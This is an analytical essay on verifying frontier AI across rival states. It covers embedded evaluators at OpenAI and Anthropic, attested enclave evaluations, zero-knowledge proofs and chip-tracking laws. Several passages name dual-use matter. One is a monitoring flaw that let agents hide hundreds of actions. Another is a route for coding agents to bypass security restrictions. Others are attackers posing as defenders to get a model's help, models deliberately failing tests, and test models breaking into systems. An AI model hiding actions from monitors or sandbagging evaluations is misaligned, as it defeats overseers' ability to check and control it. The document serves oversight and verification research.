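A pilot at OpenAI illustrates how sensitive evaluators' knowledge can be. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that between 21 July and 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test how OpenAI monitors its own AI agents. The researchers could read internal code and documents and question some technical staff. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. They also found a possible way for OpenAI's coding agents to get round security restrictions and act with their users' full permissions.

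OpenAI received a 61-page report on the findings, while the public got a broad summary. The company says it has fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, though the evaluators had not verified the fixes. Before the flaws were fixed, the full report would have helped anyone who wanted to run agents inside OpenAI without being noticed.

AI companies worry that evaluators could take proprietary information to competitors, according to CNA. A state's hackers could also steal it from a loyal evaluator. A small non-profit that holds confidential files from several developers is an attractive target, and may be easier to break into than any of the developers.

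Private evaluators have also tested models' attack skills directly. OpenAI arranged outside assessments of its earlier model GPT-5 that covered offensive cybersecurity, among other risks. If such a test requires access to the model without safeguards, the evaluator has a capable hacking tool during the test. The developer then has to stop the evaluator from using the model against real targets, as well as from taking the company's secrets.

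### The November agreements at OpenAI

On 12 September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, matched a pledge by Anthropic to host embedded evaluators with the same access as employees. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors. Apollo Research, METR and Transluce study how models behave, and Goodfire builds tools for examining what happens inside a model. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the agreements that followed Altman's pledge but argues that they fall short of it.

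The table below draws on OpenAI's descriptions, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved during training, and reinforcement learning trains a model using rewards.

| Assessor | Task | Access | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developer's controls, and whether OpenAI would detect it; six people for four months | Selected public and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data, flagged behaviour, approved staff | Two public reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information |
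| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a further test of its monitoring | Samples of checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | METR sets its own priorities within agreed limits |
| Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour; six weeks from early December | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only; selected tests, many transcripts, safety documents | Editorial control, subject to redactions; no published results on internal-only models |
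| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Main audience is OpenAI's researchers; some findings public |

The METR agreement was the least settled. OpenAI wrote that it "intended" to conduct the two assessments and had agreed only preliminarily to the second. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) found a footnote in which OpenAI conceded that METR's scope would be narrower than METR had proposed in October. (The magazine's publisher has sued OpenAI, so it isn't a neutral observer, but the footnote is OpenAI's own.)

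OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the redactions affect its conclusions. This improves on the summer pilot, in which METR and Redwood could not disclose what OpenAI had redacted. Transluce has a similar right and will also publish which requests for further access OpenAI approved or refused. It will send its unredacted findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

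A rival state would find two large gaps in these terms. Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models, which are the ones outsiders know least about. The evaluators also mostly check whether a model acts against its developer's intentions. If OpenAI's leaders ordered a model to attack a foreign network and it obeyed, Apollo could truthfully report finding no subversion, because the model would have done what its developer intended. To detect an ordered attack, the evaluators would need a mandate to examine what staff asked the models to do.

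### Paid evaluators and prior relationships

Anthropic promised more access but chose an evaluator with closer business ties. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is the consultancy Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. Anthropic says its evaluators will be able to watch training, speak with staff and examine how it builds and deploys models. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and the two firms had already announced a commercial partnership in December 2025, which includes a shared business group. Anthropic was also discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own money.

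Transluce, by contrast, accepts no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and workspace. But Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. On paper, Anthropic's evaluator can see more and has more reason to please its host. Accenture also works for the American government, including its armed forces. A Chinese company asked to accept Accenture's findings, or to give it inside access, would want to know whether the staff doing the evaluation also worked for that government.

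Goodfire's position is also awkward. Mowshowitz thinks its role looks much like contract work for OpenAI, and cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined, which suggests that it values its independence, but an evaluator that writes mainly for the company's own researchers is helping to build the product as well as judging it.

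Evaluators who work without pay can still have ties to the company they evaluate. Apollo has done joint research with OpenAI on training models not to scheme (pursue hidden aims), so it may now be judging methods it helped to study. When METR reviewed Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 without payment, Anthropic could review and edit the summary, although METR approved the final text. These ties are mostly visible, so readers can take them into account. A rival would find it harder to see what an evaluator hopes to get later, such as a job, a contract or another invitation.

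### Staff contact and the October dismissals

Outside evaluators who read a company's documents can still miss things that an employee could quickly tell them. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that evaluators at Apollo may speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches them, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, also pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

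Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo calls this confirmation an attestation, though it involves no hardware. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but if an employee told Apollo about a secret attack and OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo would need other evidence to publish the claim.

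In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the company's technical contact for the two groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack. The three said afterward that they feared OpenAI was retreating from its promise on embedded evaluators. When the November agreements appeared, Korbak called Altman's pledge "just an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly.

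OpenAI disputes that picture of the programme. A spokesperson, Gaby Raila, said no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and the company expected to deepen these relationships over time. OpenAI also said assessors can ask to speak with more employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. These replies concern the evaluators' access, and Boise State Public Radio doesn't report why the company dismissed the three. Its account doesn't establish that they lost their jobs for supporting outside scrutiny.

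Korbak had a grievance, but he also knew from experience what outside investigators needed. His claim about access is well supported, since Transluce itself says it lacks the access an employee has. His claim about OpenAI's intentions is less certain. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, and its terms will show whether the pilot was a first step toward that access or a substitute for it. Whatever the reasons for the dismissals, employees may now be more careful about what they tell evaluators.

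### How controls on evaluators affect their independence

OpenAI took sensible precautions against theft in the summer pilot. The METR and Redwood researchers had an escort on site and worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises. The November programme also provides for a secure on-site environment, disclosure of conflicts of interest, and cooling-off periods, which usually restrict where people may work after an assignment. OPCW inspectors accept somewhat similar limits.

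Limiting how much data evaluators can send out of the building can keep them from copying a model, but not from leaving with knowledge of how to attack its owner. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. At one megabyte a day, an evaluator would need about 2,700 years to copy it. But the 61-page report on OpenAI's monitoring would fit within one day's limit, and an evaluator could remember its most useful page without sending anything out.

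An evaluator could also use a model with its safeguards off to attack a real target. The developer can guard against this with network controls, by blocking outside connections and logging every request. The logs reassure a foreign government less than they reassure the developer, because that government can't see them or the room where the evaluation takes place. If the developer and evaluator are from the same country and backed by the same security service, having one watch the other may do little to reassure that government.

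The same controls let a company that owns the evaluator's laptop see every search and draft. It could learn which suspicion the evaluator was pursuing, then prepare its staff for interviews or restrict the relevant files. Nothing in CNA's account suggests that OpenAI did this, but an outsider couldn't easily rule it out. An evaluator who expects to be watched may also avoid awkward searches.

One remedy would be to record the sessions but lock the recordings. The software encrypts each recording with a key K and splits the key into two parts:

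K = a ⊕ b

Here a is a random string as long as K, and ⊕ combines two strings bit by bit. The company keeps b and a neutral arbiter keeps a. Neither part alone reveals anything about K. If the company suspects a leak, it must persuade the arbiter before anyone can watch the recording. In the meantime, the company checks only the files that the evaluator wants to take out.

This arrangement fails if the company can copy the screen before the software encrypts it. The evaluator would have to inspect the laptop, much as Iraq inspected UNSCOM's relays, and might likewise miss something hidden inside. The evaluator could bring its own laptop instead, but then the company would worry about what was hidden in it. Testing without handing over the model would give each side less to monitor, though it would not replace interviews.

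### Proposed standards and their effect on attack

Evaluators and researchers have proposed standards for embedded access, mainly to stop companies from controlling what evaluators find. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) is an open letter with more than 100 signatories. Some of them, including people from Transluce and METR, are evaluators and so have an interest in the terms. The letter lists five conditions: independent evaluators, several organisations with different expertise, openness about methods and terms, protection from retaliation, and access equal to that of highly privileged employees.

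The independence rule excludes evaluators with other significant business with the host, which would count against Accenture. It has no specific provision for evaluators with ties to a rival state or with several competing clients, though its general duty to disclose and mitigate conflicts could cover them. Protection from retaliation covers reasonable methods and unflattering findings, so a company could still act against an evaluator who stole something.

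The letter's other conditions improve the evaluation but may increase the risk of attack. Using several organisations lets them check each other, but more people then know the company's weaknesses. Privileged access lets evaluators discover misuse by the company, though it also gives them more to misuse. The letter exempts sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties, and it allows temporary redactions for security. A time limit is reasonable for a software flaw that the company will fix, but an elicitation method may still help an attacker years later.

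*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, comes closer to addressing attack. It recommends that assessments cover at least the alignment of a company's models, the monitoring of its internal agents, and those agents' security controls and permissions. An evaluator who checks permissions could find that a supposedly isolated agent can reach the internet, which was a central failure in the summer's incidents. GovAI wants assessments to be continuous, which makes it harder for a company to tidy up before a visit, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. But a quarterly report could reach a foreign victim nearly three months after an attack, so the escalation procedure GovAI also recommends would matter more in an emergency.

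Apollo Research's *All Science Papers* includes an argument for outside assessments of whole training runs, covering saved checkpoints, the tasks a model trained on, the behaviour that training rewarded and the developer's response to warning signs. Apollo wants these assessments in order to detect scheming, but they would also provide useful evidence about whether a model had been trained for attack. If a developer had rewarded a model for disabling a particular make of power-station equipment, assessors could find this in the training tasks, whereas a test of the finished model might never cover that skill. But a rival who saw those tasks would also learn how to train the same ability.

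Apollo Research has rules for its staff that bear more directly on misuse. It shares sensitive information with as few people as practical, is careful about who receives its research, and removes anyone with a financial interest in a company from the evaluation of that company. An evaluator could follow these rules and still have the wide access that the AI Evaluator Forum demands, by giving that access to only a few people. But Apollo applies the rules itself, so a developer or state that distrusts Apollo would have to take its word that it follows them.

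None of these standards was written for rivals who fear attack, so each would need additions. The host and the evaluator could agree on a list of targets that a model may be tested against when its safeguards are off, and the evaluator could use separate teams for competing developers. The standards could also require an evaluator to report a flaw only to the affected company and to delete its own record of the flaw once the company has fixed it, though nobody could verify the deletion.

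### Limited access to models that can hack

AI companies also give selected customers models with strong hacking abilities, so that defenders can fix software flaws before attackers find them. In April 2026, Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview to chosen technology companies and maintainers of important software rather than releasing it to the public. OpenAI's Daybreak programme aims to give approved defenders looser restrictions on hacking than it gives ordinary users.

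These programmes depend first on vetting, which can establish who a customer is but reveals much less about what the customer will do. A security company with an excellent reputation and a legitimate need to attack its clients' systems may still have an employee who secretly sells software flaws. Some customers also work for intelligence agencies. A foreign government might be alarmed by an approved list of American defence contractors.

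Usage monitoring can catch some of what vetting misses if the model runs on computers the developer controls. But a defender and an attacker may make the same request, such as asking the model to find a flaw in a mail server and show that it can be exploited. The developer could ask customers to register the systems they have permission to test, then flag any session that targets other systems. This would not help if a customer finds a flaw in a copy of widely used software on its own machine and later exploits that flaw in someone else's system.

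False alarms make the job harder. Suppose a programme handles 100,000 sessions a week, ten of which are preparations for an attack. A monitor that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would raise about 1,000 false alarms a week and nine correct ones. The proportion of false alarms could be higher in a programme for defenders, because so much of their ordinary work looks like hacking.

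Monitoring sometimes catches attackers. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that it had detected attackers using its coding tool in a campaign against about thirty organisations, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers got the model to help by posing as employees of a legitimate security company doing defensive tests. Anthropic banned the accounts and notified victims, but a few of the intrusions had already succeeded. The case shows that attackers will pose as the kind of customer a limited programme is meant to serve. It isn't evidence of how well such a programme works, because the tool was generally available.

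There are also reasons not to accept a developer's confidence in its monitoring without an outside test. Anthropic did not notice the break-ins by its own test models until July 2026, although it had the transcripts. The weakness that METR and Redwood found at OpenAI is another reason, although it was in the monitoring of internal agents rather than customers.

A developer that detects misuse can withdraw access quickly if the model runs on the developer's own servers. This stops the customer from finding more flaws with the model, but the customer still knows about the ones it has already found. It may also realize from the ban that it has been detected, and exploit any flaws it hasn't yet used before anyone fixes them. The developer would have to warn the makers of the affected software when it imposes the ban, and perhaps also a foreign government whose systems are at risk.

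Outside evaluators could measure detection by planting harmless imitation attacks among ordinary sessions without telling the monitoring staff. If the monitor caught all n of them, the true rate of missed attacks would, with 95% confidence, be below roughly

3/n

If evaluators planted 300 attacks and the monitoring system caught them all, its miss rate would be below about 1%. A developer could publish this figure without revealing anything about its customers. The figure would apply only to attacks like the planted ones, and a state's hackers would presumably try something the evaluators had not thought of.

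## Running an evaluation inside attested hardware

An evaluator embedded in a company learns its secrets, and the company can watch the evaluator work. A secure enclave could avoid both problems. One party loads its model into the enclave, the other loads its test questions, and the enclave releases only what both have agreed to. In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced that outside testers had evaluated one of its models this way. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) wrote in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that this protection becomes particularly important for highly sensitive tests, such as those on cybersecurity or by government bodies. Those are also the tests that rivals would find hardest to share.

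### How attestation works

The owner of a computer can normally read everything in its memory. The owner can also tell a remote user that the computer is running one program while it runs another. An enclave prevents the first by encrypting its memory with a temporary key, which the chip creates when the enclave starts and destroys when it stops. Attestation addresses the second. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe a procedure with these steps:

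1. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each processor, and the processor derives a signing key from them. The manufacturer also publishes a certificate that lets anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip.
2. As the enclave starts, each layer of software computes a hash of the next layer before handing over control. Together the hashes cover everything from the firmware to the test program.
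3. Each party sends the enclave a random number. The processor signs a report containing that number, the hashes and a new public key for receiving data.
4. Each party checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hashes with the values it expects.
5. If everything matches, each party encrypts its model or test questions and sends them in. Only this enclave can decrypt them.

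The signature in the third step is

σ = Sign(k; m, p, n)

Here k is the processor's secret signing key, m is the combined hash of the software, p is the enclave's new public key and n is the random number. A new n is used each time, so nobody can replay an old report from an untampered machine. The report includes p, so a dishonest host can't show the parties a genuine report and then give them a different key.

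A hash shows only that the software hasn't changed, so the parties also need to know which software produces the expected hash. If the software has a reproducible build, anyone who compiles the same source code gets an identical file, so each party can build the program and compute the hash itself. One honest builder who publishes a mismatch is enough to expose substituted software. The parties can't check the processor's own firmware this way because its source code is secret, so they have to trust the manufacturer for it.

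### A worked example with secret hacking tests

Suppose an American company owns a model and a Chinese institute owns 200 secret hacking tasks, some built on zero-days. Both want to know how many tasks the model can solve, but neither will hand over what it owns.

They first agree on a test program that loads the model, gives it each task, counts the successes, reports the total and erases everything else. Each side builds the program and computes its hash. They start the enclave, and each side checks the attestation for itself. The company then sends the encrypted model and the institute sends the encrypted tasks. At the end both receive a signed result:

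A = Sign(k; m, H(M), H(T), s)

H(M) and H(T) are hashes of the model and the tasks, and s is the score. If s is 63, both sides learn that this model solved 63 of these 200 tasks. The company doesn't learn what the tasks were or which ones its model solved, and the institute doesn't learn the model's weights or how the model solved any of the tasks.

Each side may also want to hide some of its code, such as a company's software for running its model, which can contain trade secrets. Trask and colleagues let a party black out parts of its code if the enclave confirms that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list. The list contains basic operations, such as adding arrays of numbers, that can't send data out of the enclave. The company can also supply a mock model that accepts the same inputs, so the institute can write and debug its tests without seeing the real one.

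### Where either side could cheat

The company could submit a weaker model than the one it uses, or train the model to fail hacking tasks on purpose. Either way, the score would be misleading even though the attestation was genuine. The institute could catch a substitution by comparing H(M) with the hash of the model the company deploys, provided that model also runs in attested hardware. The comparison wouldn't detect a model trained to fail on purpose. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that, for sufficiently advanced systems, it may be impossible to prove that a test showed a model's full ability.

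The institute could use the score to smuggle out information. A whole number from 0 to 200 can carry up to log₂ 201, or about 7.7 bits. If the institute's hidden grading code based the score on the model's weights instead of its answers, each run could reveal up to that much about the weights. This is negligible for a model that fills a terabyte, but 17 runs could reveal a 128-bit encryption key if the enclave held one. The approved list of functions wouldn't prevent this, because the code would need only simple arithmetic. Reporting only pass or fail would reduce the leak to one bit per run, and the parties could also cap the number of runs.

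A cap would also keep the company from testing hundreds of slightly different versions of its model and choosing the one with the best score. Otherwise, it could get a model that is better at hacking without seeing any of the tasks.

Hacking tests are harder to contain than written questions because the tasks may include working attacks and the model may be good at using them. Trask and colleagues speculate that if a model tampered with its test environment, the hash would stop matching and the run would halt. But *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes attestation as a signed measurement of the software loaded at launch, so a change made during the run could go unnoticed unless the enclave kept measuring itself.

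An enclave with no route to the internet would also keep an accident like those of summer 2026 from reaching real organisations. But if it released only a score, it would destroy the kind of transcripts that investigators used to explain those accidents. The enclave could instead encrypt its transcripts with a key split between the two sides, as proposed for recordings of an evaluator's sessions, so that they could open them together after an incident. The institute might still refuse this arrangement, because the transcripts would contain its tasks.

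### What the demonstrations achieved

Three projects have tried this on real hardware. In 2024 the non-profit OpenMined worked with Britain's AISI and Anthropic on a small pilot, which Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. *Attestable Audits* (2025), by Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues at the University of Cambridge, presents a prototype that publishes attested test results. The Google DeepMind project of 2026 used OpenMined's software, PySyft, which lets organisations approve and run code on data they don't show each other.

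| | OpenMined, AISI and Anthropic, 2024 | Schnabl and colleagues, 2025 | Google DeepMind and partners, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2, a public model standing in for Anthropic's | Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, public, compressed | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, proprietary |
| Test | Five rows of a public biology dataset | 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks | Unpublished prompts about harmful requests |
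| Hardware | NVIDIA H100 in Microsoft's cloud | Amazon enclave without an AI chip | One NVIDIA H100 in Google's cloud |
| Time or cost | 28 minutes, mostly spent on approvals | About 48 times the cost of an ordinary AI chip | Under 5% extra computing, a figure cited from NVIDIA |
| Main weakness | Neither side's material was secret | Slow, and compression may weaken the model | Google ran the service that checked the attestation |

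The 2024 pilot mainly tested whether two organisations could agree on what to run. It took 28 minutes even with everyone on the same call, and only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that was spent moving the files into the enclave, running the test and returning the results. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the pilot didn't protect any real secrets. Two years later, Trask and colleagues still identified legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck. Rival states would presumably need much longer, since each would search the other's code for traps.

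After the test, the enclave in Schnabl and colleagues' design publishes the attested result in a public log. When someone later uses the model, another enclave attaches a signed statement to each answer, showing that the answer came from the model that received the published score. This would help a government check that a company had not tested one model and offered its customers another.

Schnabl and colleagues' prototype was slow because Amazon's enclave had no AI chip. It produced 1.84 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) per second, compared with 202 on an ordinary AI chip. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the $0.12 cost on the AI chip. The paper gives the overhead as 21.7 times, but that figure matches its price for an ordinary processor without an enclave. Adding the enclave roughly doubled that price. Schnabl and colleagues expected the overhead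 to be as little as five times on suitable AI chips.

The prototype also had to compress the model to fit it into memory. The compressed model answered 51.4% of the questions on a general knowledge test correctly, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed version, though the set-ups also differed in other ways. A loss like that matters when testing for dangerous abilities, because the full model may have an ability that the compressed one lacks.

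AI chips with built-in enclaves have since removed most of the speed penalty. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, reports overheads below 7% for a model with 8 billion parameters and close to zero for one with 70 billion. Model size has been the harder limit. In 2024 an enclave could cover only one NVIDIA H100 chip, which has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a terabyte-sized model, which needs at least 13 such chips, would not fit. On NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips, an enclave can extend across several chips and encrypt the links between them.

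The 2026 project was the first in which both sides had something real to protect. AVERI, a research institute for AI verification, tested the Gemini model on prompts that the industry group MLCommons had held in reserve and no model had ever processed. The prompts covered cyberattacks, weapons, self-harm and other subjects. Singapore's AI safety institute then ran its own secret prompts. AVERI decrypted the model's full answers and graded them itself, so it learned much more than an agreed score. The model was a small one from 2025, and Trask and colleagues don't report how it performed.

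OpenMined says that Google DeepMind could not see the testers' prompts or the model's responses. But according to the technical paper, the project team could not replace all of Google's proprietary code with open software, so some of the code that handled the prompts could not be inspected. The operating system's source code is public, but outsiders can't reproduce individual builds because Google's private signing keys go into them. Google also signed and verified the attestation report. AVERI accepted the arrangement knowing that it could not inspect all the code.

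This strongly protected against test questions accidentally leaking into Google's training data, a main purpose of the project. It would be much less convincing to a rival who thought Google might cheat, because Google owned the model, the cloud and the service that verified them. NIST is also working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both developers and data owners, and intends the results to inform voluntary standards.

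The three projects all gave models written prompts and collected written answers. None ran a hacking test, which would also need a simulated network and the model's software tools inside the enclave. Two parties that distrust each other would then have far more code to review.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove that a statement is true without revealing why. With one, a company could prove a test score on any computer, and nobody would need to trust a chip maker. The company first publishes c, a hash of its model's weights w combined with a random number r. It then runs the tests T and proves that it knows values of w and r for which

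H(r, w) = c and Score(w, T) = s

The rival can check the proof on its own computer. It learns the score s but nothing else about the weights, and the company can't feasibly prove a false score.

Producing such a proof for an AI model takes far more computing than running the model. In 2025, Schnabl and colleagues described one system as "orders of magnitude slower". If a proof took 1,000 times as long as the test, proving a one-hour test would take about six weeks. Proving a long hacking exercise would take even longer, because the proof would have to cover the simulated network as well as the model.

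Zero-knowledge proofs also hide only the company's secrets, because the company has to run the tests to produce the proof and therefore sees them. This is acceptable for a test that is public or that its owner is ready to retire, but not for one built on zero-days. Methods for computing on encrypted data could hide the tests too, but with further overhead. An enclave is therefore the more practical choice for the Chinese institute in the example, even though it requires trusting a manufacturer.

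### What an attested score leaves unproved

If the chip and its software are sound, attestation proves that a particular program ran on a genuine chip, with particular inputs, and produced a particular output. This protects well against theft during a test, because the company never sees the tester's zero-days and the tester never controls the company's model, so neither can use what the other brought to attack a target such as a ministry or a power company.

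Attestation doesn't rule out copies of the model running elsewhere. The company still has the weights in its data centre and can run them there without attestation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests confining a model's weights to a few closely monitored data centres. That requires physical security and monitoring, possibly with sensors and location features in the chips. Someone also has to check that the company's staff have not taken a copy out.

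Attestation also doesn't prove that the agreed code is harmless. It identifies the code, but people have to review it, and if they miss a flaw, the flawed code will still have a valid hash. These reviewers can't read the secret tests. The institute's 200 tasks might include a copy of an American power company's network, in which case the American model would be helping a rival rehearse an attack on that network. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, recommend work on "meta-evaluations", which would check that a secret test measures what its owner claims. They accept that such checks may never be perfect. A neutral reviewer could read the tasks instead, but would then know about the zero-days.

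Finally, attestation does not control what either side does with the score. The company learns from a score of 63 that it may have a useful weapon, and the institute learns how far its own country is behind or ahead. The enclave would reveal less if it reported only whether the model had passed an agreed threshold. For example, it could report whether the model solved more than 50 tasks, if the two sides had agreed to add safeguards at that point.

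Some evaluations don't suit an enclave. A tester may need to train the model further or examine its internal workings, and may decide what to try next only after seeing the last result. Code for that kind of work is difficult to approve in advance. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that inspectors working in a data centre both sides trust may be a better choice.

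### When the chip maker is in a rival's country

Attestation depends entirely on the manufacturer's certificates and secret keys, which engineers call the root of trust. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA, which made the chips in OpenMined's pilots, are American companies. If the US government made one of them certify a false key, an ordinary computer could pass for an enclave. The Chinese institute would receive a report with a valid signature and the right hashes, send its tasks, and have no way of knowing that someone was reading them.

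Trask and colleagues argue that an enclave is secure unless the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer collude. That assumption is reasonable for two companies testing a chatbot, but poor for a state whose rival has legal power over both the provider and the manufacturer. They also point out that the secret firmware is the same for every customer, so a cloud operator can't alter it to target one victim. But a manufacturer could still issue a false certificate for a single machine, and an intelligence agency might accept a weakness in every chip.

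Researchers have also defeated some enclaves when they had physical access to the machines, so security depends partly on who controls the building. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that basic evaluations in enclaves are nearly solved in theory, but that existing chips probably could not withstand a determined state. It adds that a solution could take several years if the flaws cannot be fixed.

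One response is to publish the chip's design so that a rival's engineers can look for backdoors, but this doesn't show that the factory followed the design. Harack and colleagues say that nobody can check the whole structure of a finished leading-edge chip without destroying it. The parties could destroy a random sample of chips to inspect them and use the rest. This would expose a backdoor that had been built into every chip, but would probably miss one in a single chip.

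A simpler security chip would be easier to check. Harack and colleagues note that verification hardware outside the AI chip may not need the latest manufacturing methods, so rivals could make it together in an older factory. Bucknall and colleagues think that cooperation should start at the lowest possible layer of hardware and software. But if the AI chip handles the unencrypted model and tasks, the rival has to trust that chip as well, or at least make sure it can't send anything out.

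Another response is to run the same test on chips from several manufacturers, perhaps one American and one Chinese, and accept the score only if the results agree. Schnabl and colleagues point out that this makes a result harder to fake but secrets easier to steal, because every chip has to receive the model and the tests. Suppose that each of n manufacturers' chips has an independent chance p of being compromised. Then

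chance that someone can fake the result = pⁿ

chance that someone can steal the secrets = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 10%, adding a second manufacturer cuts the risk of a fake result from 10% to 1% but raises the risk of theft from 10% to 19%. That is a good trade for a public test on a public model, but not for zero-days or proprietary weights, where theft is the greater danger.

Harack and colleagues' most promising proposal is a neutral data centre that the rivals would build, maintain and guard together. Both sides would inspect the hardware on arrival and monitor it continuously. A false certificate would be harder to exploit, because both sides would know which machine they were using. A hidden backdoor would also be less useful if the building's only connection to the outside were a narrow channel for encrypted inputs and agreed scores. Harack and colleagues suggest adding a second verification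 system, based on network equipment, so that the result doesn't depend on a single root of trust.

Such a data centre would make the chip maker's nationality less important, but it would need the guards and inspectors that remote attestation was supposed to make unnecessary. The two sides would also have to agree on where to build it.

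## Monitoring devices in AI chips and data centres

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over the H20, an AI chip that Nvidia had weakened to meet American limits on exports to China. Fortune (2025) reported that the regulator worried that someone could track the chips and turn them off remotely, and that it demanded an explanation and supporting documents. Nvidia replied that its chips have no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely.

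According to Export Compliance Daily's *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible Security Risks of Exported H20 Chips* (2025), the Chinese regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for location tracking in exported chips. It also claimed that American experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and shutdown technology was mature. Neither point shows that the H20 had such a feature, since Nvidia could have had the technology without putting it in that chip. But Nvidia's denial was no easier to check, because Chinese engineers would have had to rule out a hidden function anywhere in the chip or its secret firmware.

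Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that its chips should never have a kill switch, a feature for disabling them remotely, and lists medical scanners and air-traffic radar among the machines that use the chips. Nvidia has since begun to offer location tracking openly, and Congress has come close to requiring some form of it.

### American proposals for locating chips

Members of the US Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop smugglers from taking advanced AI chips to China. The bill as it stood that month defined a "chip security mechanism" broadly enough to cover software, hardware or a physical safeguard. It also required the Commerce and Defense departments to study ways to modify the functions of illegally acquired chips. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy argued that manufacturers would in effect be installing a kill switch. That overstates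 the bill, which only required a study of such changes, but a Chinese regulator could easily have read it the same way.

Lawmakers later softened it. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that a House committee approved the bill in March 2026 by 42 votes to 0, without making location tracking or remote shutdown compulsory. In June the bill's Republican sponsor, Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered a text that would give the Commerce Department a year to require some way of detecting diverted chips. It lists three main options:

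- Someone audits or counts the chips at the site approved for them.
- A company that controls the chips regularly states that it can account for all of them. The company must have its headquarters in the United States, belong to one that does, or satisfy the department that it is reliable.
- The chip answers a signal, or ping, from a trusted server, and the delay shows roughly how far away it is.

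The ping works because signals take time to travel. If a reply arrives after t milliseconds, the distance d between the chip and the server is at most

d = vt/2

where v is the signal's speed, about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre. A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds is therefore no more than about 400 km away, which rules out mainland China. A smuggler can delay the reply, but that only makes the chip look farther away. The main weakness is the secret key with which the chip signs its reply. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), warns that someone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location. For example, a small device in Singapore could answer for a chip in Shanghai.

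Huizenga's text does not direct the department to require a kill switch, a geofence (which stops a chip from working outside an approved area) or physical changes to hardware for checking location. But it does not stop manufacturers from adding such features or Congress from requiring them later.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could of course do it. The representatives put nothing in writing and Nvidia did not comment, so this is only Foster's account.

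Nvidia's own product supports him, though. Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (30 November 2026) reported that Nvidia would require neoclouds (companies that rent out AI computing) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that an open-source program on each server reads data about the chips and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. On newer chips, it also uses attestation to confirm that the parts are genuine. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software already covers more than 100,000 chips and that Nvidia also plans to inspect customers' sites.

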